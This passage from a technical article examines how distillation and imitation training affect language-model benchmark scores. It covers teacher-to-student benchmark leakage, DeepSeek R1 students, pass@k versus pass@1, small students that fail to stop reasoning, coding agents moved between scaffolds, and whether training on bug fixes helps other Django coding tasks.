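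A search for overlap between the student's training questions and GPQA would find nothing, because the leaked information is in the numbers the teacher attached to the medical questions. When Mansurov and colleagues replaced all the questions and answers with random characters, the student still scored 49%. The likely explanation is that memorizing GPQA changed the teacher's parameters, which affect the numbers it produces for any input. A student that matches enough of those numbers becomes an approximate copy of the teacher, including its memorized answers. Hinton and colleagues' student recognized 3s for much the same reason, although it had seen none in training. An auditor would therefore have to examine the teacher's training data as well as the student's.

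This was an extreme test, and it probably overstates the danger for most current models. The teacher had memorized the whole benchmark, and training the student required the teacher's raw scores, which outsiders can't get from a commercial model. The test covered only multiple-choice questions. The leak may also be weaker in newer models. A Llama student with 3 billion parameters reached only 39%, although its teacher had scored 100%, and some of that 39% may be the student's own ability. If a contaminated teacher passed on answers through written solutions instead, those solutions could at least be searched for benchmark text.

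### Distilled reasoning models

The pessimism of 2023 didn't last. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. To test whether a small model could do as well without a teacher, it also trained one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps.

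| Test (one attempt) | Distilled from R1 | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| MATH-500, mathematics | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 57.2% | 40.2% |
| Average | 71.55% | 58.45% |

Contamination of the base model can't easily explain the gap, since both versions started from the same model. The distillation data could still have contained reworded test questions. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a run of ten words with a test question, but acknowledges that this doesn't catch paraphrases.

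R1's samples were better teaching material than the 2023 chat logs because they showed how to work through a problem and were closer to what the tests measure. A small number of such samples may be enough. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on 920 of R1's solutions, about 15% of them wrong. The fine-tuned model beat others built from the same base and trained by reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of problems. So few solutions can't contain much new mathematics for a model of that size. The model more likely learned to work at greater length and make better use of what it already knew. But the 920 problems came from past AIME contests, so it had also practised for that kind of test.

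The gains can be very uneven across benchmarks. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3%. Comparing the two models by AIME alone would be misleading, because the student trailed GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond (33.8% to 49.9%) and LiveCodeBench (16.9% to 32.9%).

To isolate the effect of written reasoning, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, had one large Qwen3 model answer every prompt twice, once with reasoning switched on and once with it off. They then trained matching pairs of student models on the two sets of answers. With a general set of prompts, the 14-billion-parameter student trained on the reasoning scored 74.7% on open-ended mathematics, compared with 53.6% for the one trained on the plain answers.

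When all the prompts were about mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter student trained on reasoning scored 12 points higher on open-ended mathematics than the one trained on plain answers, but 11 points lower on general open-ended tasks such as reading comprehension. At half a billion parameters, the student trained on reasoning did worse than its counterpart on everything, including mathematics. The students trained on plain answers to the same prompts kept their general skills, so the long reasoning probably caused the damage.

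### When reinforcement learning does better

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models of various sizes by either distillation or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gave better results in every case but one, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model built for mathematics.

The difference in teachers probably explains much of this. R1 has 671 billion parameters and was far stronger than any 32-billion-parameter model of its time, so its solutions contained steps that the student would rarely have found by itself. Javaheri and colleagues mostly used a much weaker teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so their students had less to gain from copying it.

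They also gave both methods the same training questions, whereas DeepSeek's two models learned from different material. Their tests were easier too: GSM8K, MATH-500 and one other set of mathematics problems. DeepSeek's distilled model led by less than three points on MATH-500, and most of its advantage came from AIME and LiveCodeBench.

Developers can combine distillation with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues could test the two in sequence only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, and in those models distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the highest accuracy. Distillation alone also raised pass@k at large k more than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that the teacher's text had given the students more ways to reach a correct answer.

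### More reliable, or able to solve more?

A student that scores higher on single attempts may have learned to solve new problems, or it may be more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes. Comparing pass@1 with pass@k for a large k helps distinguish these cases, because a model that can solve a problem even occasionally will probably solve it at least once in many attempts.

A hypothetical test has two problems, and a student model attempts each one 100 times. Before distillation, it solves the first problem 40 times and the second twice. After distillation, it solves the first 90 times and never solves the second.

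| | First problem | Second problem | pass@1 | pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 21% | 88% |
| After | 90 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 45% | 50% |

The standard estimator puts pass@50 before training at almost exactly 100% for the first problem and about 75% for the second (1 − C(98, 50)/C(100, 50)), an average of 88%. Training more than doubled the student's accuracy on single attempts but reduced the number of problems it solves from two to one.

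Most of the research on this question concerns on-policy distillation, which differs from what DeepSeek did. The student writes its own solution, and the teacher writes nothing. The teacher only computes how likely it would have been to choose each token that the student chose. The training signal for a token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a 20% chance and the teacher gives it 60%, the signal is positive and the student becomes more likely to choose that token next time, or less likely if the percentages are reversed. Because the student never sees a solution written by the teacher, we expect it mainly to get better at approaches it already tries occasionally.

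Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, found this with a 1.5-billion-parameter student on the 90 problems of AIME 2024 to 2026. They collected 256 attempts per problem before and after distillation. When only the distilled student had solved a problem, they gave the original student 768 more attempts, and they checked disputed solutions by hand. The original student could solve 73 problems. After distillation, it solved 65 with one teacher and 63 with another, none of them new, although one of the teachers had raised its average accuracy from 21% to 37%. The evidence that the student lost problems is weaker than the evidence that it gained none, because the distilled students got no extra attempts at the problems they had missed. Both teachers had also started out as the same model as the student, so there may have been few solutions that they could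 produce and it couldn't.

In a related method called self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, but with the correct solution in its prompt. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) reports the results of three such methods on 22 problems that the original model had failed in all 48 attempts. Each method produced only three correct answers across the 22 problems. The largest gains came on problems that the model could already solve sometimes.

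The pattern doesn't hold in every subject. In *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight teacher-student pairs. One student gained 7.8 points on AIME 2024 with a single attempt but lost 16.7 points, or five of the thirty questions, with 1,024 attempts. But in programming and factual questions, the distilled students stayed ahead even with the largest number of attempts. On the programming test MBPP+, one student's lead grew from 2.3 points with one attempt to 18.8 points with 512.

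Part of the contrast between mathematics and programming may come from lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given question about 64% of the time. A student model whose answers have become more consistent makes fewer different guesses, so it is less likely to get the right answer by chance. A program is unlikely to pass a set of tests by chance, so pass@k at large k is probably a better measure of ability in programming than in mathematics.

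### Students that can't stop

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) examines on-policy distillation in especially small students. Its researchers used Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3 models with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters as students. They first fine-tuned each student on 5,878 short solutions so that it learned the format of a reasoning model, then distilled it on about 13,600 mathematics problems. They tested the students on AIME 2026, on a second competition called AMC 2023 and on 200 GSM8K questions, with 32 or 48 attempts at each. These are the averages over the three tests:

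| Student | One attempt, before → after | At least one success in all attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 53.2% → 65.1% | 76.8% → 85.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 35.8% → 39.2% | 66.4% → 62.8% |
| 0.6 billion | 23.8% → 29.4% | 59.1% → 52.1% |

The researchers emphasise that no distilled student did as well in one attempt as it had done in 48 attempts before training. That result is rather easy to get, because 48 attempts are a great advantage over one. The last column is more informative. The two smaller students became more accurate on single attempts, but the number of problems they could solve at all did not grow and may have shrunk. Across all of the study's training setups, problems that a student had never solved before accounted for at most an eighth of its gain on single attempts.

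The largest student is an exception. On AIME 2026, the number of questions it solved at least once in 48 attempts rose from 12 to 21. This may be new ability, but 48 attempts aren't enough to be sure. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 62% chance of failing it 48 times in a row, so the student may have been able to solve some of the nine extra questions occasionally before.

The smaller students' scores also don't show how often they fail to finish. A reasoning model has to give its answer before it reaches a length limit. After distillation, 63% of the smallest student's attempts reached that limit, up from 39%. The share of its attempts with only wrong answers fell from 43% to 13%, but the share with no answer rose from 33% to 58%. The correct number appeared somewhere in the working of about a quarter of the unfinished attempts, compared with the 4% expected by chance,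 so the student had often reached the right value and kept writing.

The training signal explains why. When a student ended its working, the teacher usually gave stopping a high probability too. But when a student ran on, the teacher hardly ever gave stopping a probability above one in ten million, so the signal did not train the student to stop. Distillation kept the stops that came after correct answers and removed most of the others. Before distillation, about half of the largest student's stops came after a correct answer, but only 4% of the smallest student's did, so distillation left the smallest student with almost no stops.

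Some of these scores depend heavily on the grading rule, which counted an attempt as correct if any answer the model marked as final was right. After a different first stage of training, the 1.7-billion-parameter student marked an average of 185 answers as final per attempt. It scored 39.4%, but only 25.6% without the credit for listing several different answers.

Some of the largest gains come from learning to follow the answer format. The researchers also distilled a version of the smallest student that had no prior fine-tuning, and its GSM8K score rose from 8.7% to 68.9%. Before distillation, it had marked a final answer in only about a fifth of its attempts across the three tests, so much of the improvement probably came from learning to mark one.

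### How much thirty questions can show

Many of these conclusions rest on AIME's thirty questions a year. If a model has a 50% chance on each question and attempts each once, its score has a standard error of about nine points, so a score anywhere from 32% to 68% would be unsurprising. Reducing the standard error to two points would take about 625 questions.

Repeated attempts remove only part of this noise. DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts per question, so luck on individual attempts had little effect on its AIME scores. But a model might score higher or lower on another thirty questions, and more attempts at the same thirty can't show that. *Solving Without Stopping* accounts for this by resampling the questions to compute its confidence intervals. Its largest student gained 30 points on AIME 2026, with an interval from 13 to 47 points. On the 200 GSM8K questions, the interval for the same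 measure is less than four points wide.

Researchers can also raise a score unintentionally by testing a model at several points during training and reporting the best result. Robert and Qader cite the study that introduced one form of self-distillation, in which a small Qwen model scored 43.9% on AIME 2025 at its best but 41.1% at the end of training. They also warn that Qwen models sometimes improve on mathematics tests even when the training signal is random, which researchers have not seen in Llama or OLMo models. Most of the students described here are Qwen models. To guard against this effect, Boizard and colleagues repeated their experiment with a Nemotron teacher and students from Google's Gemma 3 family, and their main findings held.

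## Open coding agents moved to an unfamiliar scaffold

A small model trained on a coding agent's trajectories may mainly learn one scaffold's commands, output format and usual order of work. If so, its score should collapse when it attempts the same tasks in a different scaffold. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested this on four open models of about 30 billion parameters. All four lost points in at least one new scaffold, and one fell from 52.6% to 8.4%. But in most of the new scaffolds, they still did much better than the models they had started from.

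### One set of tasks, four scaffolds

The agents had one attempt at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 100 turns. Researchers recorded most of the open trajectory collections in a scaffold called OpenHands. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding tool, and OpenCode is a similar open-source program. Both have a separate planning phase before the agent edits anything. The mini-swe-agent scaffold is about 100 lines long and gives the model only a command line.

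Claude Code normally works only with Anthropic's models. To use it with a different model, Thangarajah and colleagues placed a program between the two. The program translates each request for the substitute model and translates the reply back, so Claude Code runs unchanged.

Three of the models started as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) was trained on about 18,000 OpenHands trajectories from a much larger Qwen model. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) was trained on trajectories that another large model, GLM-4.6, produced in the SWE-agent scaffold. The third, from *Nex-N1* (Nex-AGI Team, 2025), was trained on trajectories from many scaffolds. The company Nebius trained the fourth model, starting from a different Qwen3 model and using OpenHands trajectories.

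The numbers in brackets in the table are each model's gain, in percentage points, over its base model in the same scaffold. A dagger marks a score that Thangarajah and colleagues took from earlier reports rather than measuring it themselves.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6%† (+23.6) | 44.2% (+21.0) | 8.4% (−10.0) | 37.6% (+29.6) |
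| SERA | 54.2%† (+25.2) | 33.4% (+10.2) | 35.8% (+17.4) | 26.4% (+18.4) |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5%† (+21.5) | 50.8% (+27.6) | 26.2% (+7.8) | 15.6% (+7.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2%† | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7%† (+24.5) | 46.0% (+19.2) | 35.8% (+8.2) | 20.4% (+6.4) |

The OpenHands column is the least reliable because all four fine-tuned models' scores come from their own developers. Tao and colleagues reported 23.2% for the base Qwen3-32B in OpenHands, while Thangarajah and colleagues reported 29.0%. With the lower figure, SWE-Lego's gain in OpenHands would be 29.4 points. SWE-Lego's score also rose from 52.6% to 57.6% when the test environment included the project's later history, where an agent can look up the fix.

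SERA's 54.2% probably doesn't belong in the column. Shen and colleagues trained SERA on SWE-agent's formats and warn that it does worse with others, so the score more likely comes from a run with SWE-agent. The other three columns are safer to compare because one team ran all of those tests.

### Tool calls that the scaffold couldn't read

An agent acts by writing tool calls, each with a tool's name and arguments in a format the scaffold's parser can read. Small errors can make a call fail. For example, when specifying which lines to view, SWE-Lego's teacher sometimes gave the range as text instead of the pair of numbers the tool required. Tao and colleagues corrected such calls automatically while collecting the training data.

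SWE-Lego learned to write calls that OpenHands could parse but OpenCode could not. Most of its trajectories in OpenCode contained no usable action. It scored 8.4% there, ten points below its own base model, so the training lowered its performance in this scaffold. That score is poor evidence of whether SWE-Lego can fix bugs, because it solved 44.2% of the same tasks in Claude Code. The gap of almost 36 points is a rough measure of how much failing to follow a scaffold's format can lower a score.

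Smaller mismatches are harder to notice. Shen and colleagues wrote a program that lets SERA work inside Claude Code. Besides translating tool names, it has to adjust file paths and reproduce the whitespace and directory listings that SERA saw in training. If one of these details is wrong, SERA can get stuck repeatedly checking an edit it has already made correctly. Someone reading the log could easily mistake this for poor judgement.

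Thangarajah and colleagues also tried Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but it stopped responding after 10 to 18 exchanges and never produced a patch. They left it out. The model would have scored zero because of a connection fault if they had counted it.

### Context windows that didn't fit

SERA and Nex-N1 at first failed completely in Claude Code for a different reason. Both were trained with a context window of 32,768 tokens, which has to hold both the input and the output. Claude Code has a fixed output limit of 32,000 tokens. If it reserves all of them, only 768 tokens remain for the instructions, the issue and the code, and the request fails.

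Thangarajah and colleagues got around this by extending the models' context windows with a technique called YaRN, and the table gives the scores after the extension. SERA still scored only 33.4% in Claude Code. The extension may have contributed to that low score, but Nex-N1's window was extended the same way and it scored 50.8%, slightly above its OpenHands score.

### How much of the training survived

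Outside the OpenHands column, the table has twelve comparisons between a fine-tuned model and its base, and the fine-tuned model scores higher in eleven. The smallest of those gains, 6.4 points or 32 tasks, is more than chance would usually produce. SWE-Lego gained 23.6 points in OpenHands and kept most or all of that improvement in two of its three new scaffolds, gaining 21.0 points in Claude Code and 29.6 in mini-swe-agent.

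This is hard to reconcile with the claim that imitation teaches only format, because a model that had learned only OpenHands's layout should have no advantage in a scaffold with different commands. The claim did fit SWE-Llama in 2023, which learned to produce readable patches but hardly ever fixed a bug.

But the surviving gains may not all be debugging skill. An agent also has to learn working habits, such as reproducing the bug before editing and finishing within the turn limit. Tao and colleagues tracked the failures of a smaller, 8-billion-parameter SWE-Lego over its four passes through the training data. Early on, 39% of its failures were cases where it hadn't reproduced the bug. After one pass these had disappeared, and 35% of failures came from running out of turns. Later, the main problems were looking or editing in the wrong place and writing the wrong fix. Good working habits are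 useful in any scaffold with a command line, and the base model scored only 8.0% in mini-swe-agent, so they could have raised its score a lot.

Shen and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of format from the other effects of training. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,200 trajectories that included the teacher's written reasoning, and it scored 41.0%. When they deleted the reasoning and trained on only the tool calls, it scored 23.0%, slightly below the 24.4% they list for the model before this training, so correctly formatted tool calls alone brought no gain. However, training on bare tool calls may also have discouraged the model from reasoning, which could hide a benefit from the format.

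The correctness of the teacher's work made little difference to the students' scores. In SERA's method, the teacher changes some code and then tries to reproduce the change from a written description. Shen and colleagues compared the original and reproduced changes line by line, and trained separate students on close matches, partial matches and unchecked attempts. With up to 7,400 trajectories, the students scored about the same. They were probably learning how to search a project and turn a request into an edit, more than how to fix particular bugs.

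All of these scores come from the same 500 tasks, so they can't show whether the training also helps with other kinds of coding work.

Fine-tuning clearly caused the OpenCode failure, but some of the other losses were already present in the base models. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the sensitivity to scaffolds, because the base models' scores vary less in percentage points. Qwen3-32B's scores span 21 points, while those of its three fine-tuned versions span between 28 and 44. But Qwen3-32B starts at only 29%, so it has fewer points to lose. Moving from the OpenHands column to mini-swe-agent, it loses 72% of its score, compared with 29% for SWE-Lego, 51% for SERA and 69% for Nex-N1. The Nebius model fits their explanation better, since it loses 59% and its base loses 44%.

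### Planning as the suspected cause

Unreadable tool calls and short context windows don't explain every drop, and Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that planning habits explain much of the rest. They distinguish explicit planning, where the agent writes a plan before it acts, from implicit planning, which covers how the agent divides up the work, when it stops reading and starts editing, and what it does after a failure. Because scaffolds encourage different habits, a model that has learned OpenHands's habits might work badly in Claude Code even if every tool call is readable.

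They first asked two of the fine-tuned models to write a plan before starting. The Nebius model improved from 46.0% to 48.4% in Claude Code and from 35.8% to 38.0% in OpenCode. Nex-N1 improved from 50.8% to 52.8% in Claude Code and from 26.2% to 28.0% in OpenCode. These gains are small compared with the losses. Nex-N1 had scored 24.3 points lower in OpenCode than in OpenHands, and planning recovered 1.8 of those points.

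The main experiment used another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, and kept it in Claude Code throughout. Only the source of the plan changed.

| Who wrote the plan | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 42.8% |
| The model itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% or 56.0%, depending on settings |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the 15-point gain from Sonnet's plans solely to the quality of the plans, and say it is larger than the losses from switching scaffolds. The gain is larger than SWE-Lego's 8.4-point loss in Claude Code, but smaller than seven of the eleven drops from the OpenHands column.

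A good plan may also have told the smaller model where the bug was and how to fix it, since the planner could explore the project for up to 500 turns before the smaller model began its 100. Claude may have remembered some of the fixes, as OpenAI's probe found signs of such recall in Opus 4.5. The experiment shows that a weak model does better when given a strong model's diagnosis, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar planning habits caused the drops in the first table.

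### A remedy from 576 trajectories

Thangarajah and colleagues then tried to train the model itself to plan better. They had GLM-4.7, a large open-weight model, plan and carry out repairs inside Claude Code, and kept the 576 trajectories that ended in a correct fix. They trained one copy of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on only the planning phases of these trajectories and another on both the planning and the repairs.

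In Claude Code, the copy trained only on planning improved from 42.8% to 53.8% without writing a plan first. Writing a plan didn't raise its score further (53.2%). The copy trained on both phases scored 52.8% without a plan and 55.8% with one. Thangarajah and colleagues infer that the planning phases taught implicit habits, and that a model learns to use a written plan only by seeing repairs that follow one.

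Another explanation is that the planning data also taught the model Claude Code's format. The data contains 14,162 turns, or about 25 per trajectory, and the planning phase involves exploring the code in Claude Code, so even the copy trained only on planning got a lot of practice in the test scaffold. A third copy trained only on the repairs would have helped separate the two explanations. Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no such control, and that scaffolds differ in tool formats and context handling as well as in planning.

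The results in other scaffolds also suggest that much of the gain was specific to Claude Code. These are the scores of the copy trained on both phases, with no written plan:

| Scaffold | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (used in training) | 42.8% | 52.8% | 10.0 |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.6% | 1.6 |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4% | 39.2% | 3.8 |

The paper's headline gains are 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-swe-agent, the two unfamiliar scaffolds, but these compare the trained model with a plan to the untrained model without one. When both write a plan, the gains are 2.0 and 5.2 points. Shen and colleagues found that scores from repeated runs of one coding agent typically have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the OpenCode gain could well be noise, while the mini-swe-agent gain is more convincing.

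The trained model did well in a newer version of Claude Code, scoring 54.6% without a plan and 57.2% with one, but the untrained model has no score in that version. Thangarajah and colleagues didn't try the remedy on SWE-Lego or the other models that had lost so much, so nobody knows whether it would work on them.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning in new scaffolds

In reinforcement learning, a model finds its own solutions, so it may depend less on a teacher's habits. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on tasks from Kaggle, a site for data competitions. In these tasks, an agent receives a dataset, trains a predictive model on it and submits predictions.

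Reinforcement learning needs thousands of attempts, and on the original tasks a single run of the agent's code took about 196 seconds. Zhou and colleagues cut this to 14 seconds with a method called SandMLE, in which language models invented 848 similar tasks with only 50 to 200 examples each. One set of Qwen3 models learned from these tasks by reinforcement learning, in a simple scaffold called ReAct. For comparison, another set imitated Claude Sonnet 4.5's trajectories on 60 real competition tasks.

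Both sets then moved to other scaffolds. The table gives the share of 62 competitions in the MLE-Dojo benchmark for which each model submitted a valid file:

| Model and scaffold | Base | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, MLE-Agent | 27.4% | 3.2% | 40.3% |
| 30 billion, MLE-Agent | 71.0% | 17.7% | 83.9% |
| 14 billion, AIDE | 74.2% | 62.9% | 75.8% |
| 30 billion, AIDE | 59.7% | 66.1% | 77.4% |

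In MLE-Agent, the larger model made 44 valid submissions before imitation training and 11 after. MLE-Dojo also scores each result by its rank among human competitors, and on this measure the base model got 29.1 and the imitation-trained model 7.3. If invalid submissions count as zero, the average valid submission scored about 41 for both, so quality doesn't seem to have dropped. The main effect of imitation training was apparently to make the model worse at submitting a usable file, though the 11 competitions may have been easier ones.

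The reinforcement-trained models did better than their base in every row, but they had two advantages over the imitation-trained models. They trained on 848 tasks rather than 60, and their reward gave 0.3 out of a possible 1.0 for producing a valid file, which is what this table measures. The larger imitation-trained model did beat its base in AIDE. SWE-Lego, which was trained to imitate about 18,000 trajectories, held up much better in two of its three new scaffolds, so the brittleness may come partly from a small training set.

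Imitation can also improve format compliance in a familiar scaffold. On a smaller test of 22 competitions in ReAct, an 8-billion-parameter model trained only by reinforcement learning submitted valid files for 63.6% of the competitions. Training it by imitation first raised that to 90.9%, but both versions won medals in five competitions. Zhou and colleagues likewise credit imitation with improving format compliance and reinforcement learning with improving reasoning.

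### Training in many scaffolds

A developer can also train a model in many scaffolds so that it depends less on any one of them. *Nex-N1* reports strong generalization from training with more than 200 automatically generated agent frameworks and seven tool-call formats. The DCAS results only partly support that claim. Nex-N1 did as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands, but it fell to 26.2% in OpenCode and 15.6% in mini-swe-agent, less than eight points above its base model in both.

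DeepSeek had more success with a far larger model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports the model's scores in eight setups on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. Three of the setups are modes of DeepSeek's own scaffold, DeepSeek Harness. DeepSeek had trained the model with reinforcement learning in several of the scaffolds tested.

| Setup | Named as a training scaffold | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
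|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | No | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | Yes | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | Yes | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | Yes | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | Yes | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | Yes | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | No | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | Yes | 65.5% | 85.0% |

The lowest DeepSWE score is 88% of the highest, whereas SWE-Lego's score in OpenCode was only 16% of its score in OpenHands. DeepSWE scores from four versions of Claude Code were within 1.4 points of each other. DeepSeek takes this as evidence that the model's skills don't depend on one scaffold's conventions.

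Most of the scaffolds in the table were familiar to the model, though. DeepSeek names all of them in its account of training except mini-swe-agent and Codex, and mini-swe-agent closely resembles the Minimal mode, since both offer a single command-line tool. Codex is therefore the better test of an unfamiliar scaffold. The model did about as well in Codex as in OpenCode, where it had trained, but DeepSeek had adapted Codex's tool definitions for the test, which may have made it easier.

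The contrast with Nex-N1 could have causes other than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's model has 552 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as Nex-N1, and a model of that size may be better at following a new tool's instructions. DeepSeek also ended the model's training by distilling from more than 40 teacher models. To find out which mattered, someone would have to train models of the same size on the same tasks, varying only the number of scaffolds and the training method.

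Even the stable scores can be misleading when models are compared. In DeepSeek's main results, the model scores 74.2% on DeepSWE in the benchmark's official scaffold, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 74.0% and well ahead of Kimi K3 at 67.5%. It scored 65.5% in OpenCode, but there are no OpenCode scores for the other two, so a customer using OpenCode can't tell from these figures which of the three would do best. Thangarajah and colleagues recommend that developers publish scores from several scaffolds, including at least one that the model never trained in.

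## Django: whether training on bug fixes improves other coding work

Thangarajah and colleagues moved models between scaffolds but always gave them the same kind of task, fixing a reported bug in an existing project. *Hybrid-Gym* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of how people actually use coding agents, in which more than 70% of requests were for other kinds of software work.

In August 2026, Shibaev and colleagues tested whether training on bug fixes improves other coding work. They gave different coding tasks to seven public models that had gained between 13 and 33 points on SWE-bench Verified from such training. In most comparisons, the models did worse than the ones they were trained from.

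### Three tasks from one project

Django is a good place to look for transfer, meaning improvement on tasks a model didn't train on, because 46% of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django. A model whose score on that benchmark has risen a lot is very probably better at fixing Django's bugs. If it has learned something general about working with code, it should also be better at other Django tasks.

Shibaev and colleagues built three tasks from Django 4.0.4, released in April 2022. In method generation, the model receives a file with the body of one method removed and a short description of what the method should do, and writes the body. In method completion, it receives the file up to about halfway through a method, with no description, and writes the rest of the method. In program repair, it receives the errors from Django's tests and a file containing one broken method, and must find and correct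 the method. Most of the broken methods are failed attempts by Qwen3 models to write them.

The researchers identified the tests that check each method by replacing the method's body with a single line that returns nothing and noting which tests failed. An answer counts as correct only if it passes all of those tests. The median method is four lines long.

Shibaev and colleagues used 3,180 methods for training and 359 for testing. Classes in Django often inherit code from one another, so a method in the training set could reveal the code of a closely related one in the test set. To prevent this, they put each class in the same set as all its ancestors and descendants. They also tested the models on 341 problems added since October 2024 to LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming puzzles.

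In these tests, the model received one prompt and gave one answer, with no scaffold. Each table entry gives the base model's score and then the trained model's, in percent. The SWE-bench scores come from earlier reports.

| Trained model | Base model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0 → 37.2 | 64.1 → 66.6 | 60.2 → 48.8 | 47.4 → 13.9 | 28.2 → 25.8 |
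| Skywork-SWE | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0 → 38.0 | 64.1 → 68.8 | 60.2 → 57.7 | 47.4 → 41.8 | 28.2 → 27.3 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0 → 40.2 | 64.1 → 66.6 | 60.2 → 55.2 | 47.4 → 40.1 | 28.2 → 25.2 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0 → 34.4 | 64.1 → 67.4 | 60.2 → 58.2 | 47.4 → 40.7 | 28.2 → 29.6 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.8 → 19.0 | 52.9 → 54.9 | 51.0 → 41.2 | 17.8 → 15.0 | 15.2 → 17.3 |
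| SWE-agent-LM-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.8 → 15.2 | 52.9 → 5.9 | 51.0 → 2.2 | 17.8 → 1.7 | 15.2 → 6.7 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | Qwen3-32B | 23.0 → 42.2 | 67.4 → 67.7 | 43.5 → 44.3 | 46.8 → 51.3 | 61.0 → 60.1 |

Outside SWE-bench, 18 of the 28 scores fell and ten rose. Six of the seven models got slightly better at writing methods, but six got worse at completing them and six at repairing them. The losses on repair are surprising because repair is the task closest to the models' training.

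Many of the changes are small enough to be chance. For example, SWE-agent-LM-32B and its base model wrote 213 of the same methods correctly. Based on the overall scores, SWE-agent-LM-32B must also have gotten about 26 methods right that its base model got wrong, and about 17 wrong that its base model got right.

The largest losses were partly due to formatting. SWE-agent-LM-7B often wrapped its answers in agent-style tags that the grading program couldn't read. Across the three Django tasks, 47% of the cases where a correct answer became a failure came from formatting or indentation, and the rest came from real mistakes in the code. Shibaev and colleagues name SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM as the two models that sometimes failed to follow instructions. Without those two, the average Django score falls only from 53.0% to 51.4%. The other five models were therefore about as good at these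 tasks as before, despite gaining 17 to 33 points on SWE-bench.

### Training on one Django task at a time

Shibaev and colleagues also fine-tuned the two Qwen2.5-Coder models themselves on the 3,180 training methods, one task at a time. The table gives each score before and after training, in percent.

| Model and training task | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
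| 32B, generation | 64.1 → 71.0 | 60.2 → 54.6 | 47.4 → 42.9 | 28.2 → 22.9 |
| 32B, completion | 64.1 → 66.0 | 60.2 → 74.7 | 47.4 → 24.5 | 28.2 → 25.2 |
| 32B, repair | 64.1 → 69.1 | 60.2 → 56.8 | 47.4 → 56.3 | 28.2 → 25.5 |
| 7B, generation | 52.9 → 58.2 | 51.0 → 50.1 | 17.8 → 15.9 | 15.2 → 16.4 |
| 7B, completion | 52.9 → 19.8 | 51.0 → 64.1 | 17.8 → 1.4 | 15.2 → 15.0 |
| 7B, repair | 52.9 → 55.7 | 51.0 → 51.3 | 17.8 → 41.0 | 15.2 → 15.0 |

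Every model improved by 5 to 23 points on the task it was trained on. Of the 18 scores on tasks the models weren't trained on, 13 fell. The smaller model trained on completion had overfitted to that task's output format, and its score for writing whole methods dropped from 52.9% to 19.8%.

Training a model with three passes over a few thousand short methods, always in the same format, is a fairly easy way to produce a specialist, and few people would expect it to make the model a better programmer in general. The experiment is more useful as a warning to developers, who would have seen a clear improvement if they had tested these models only on the practised task.

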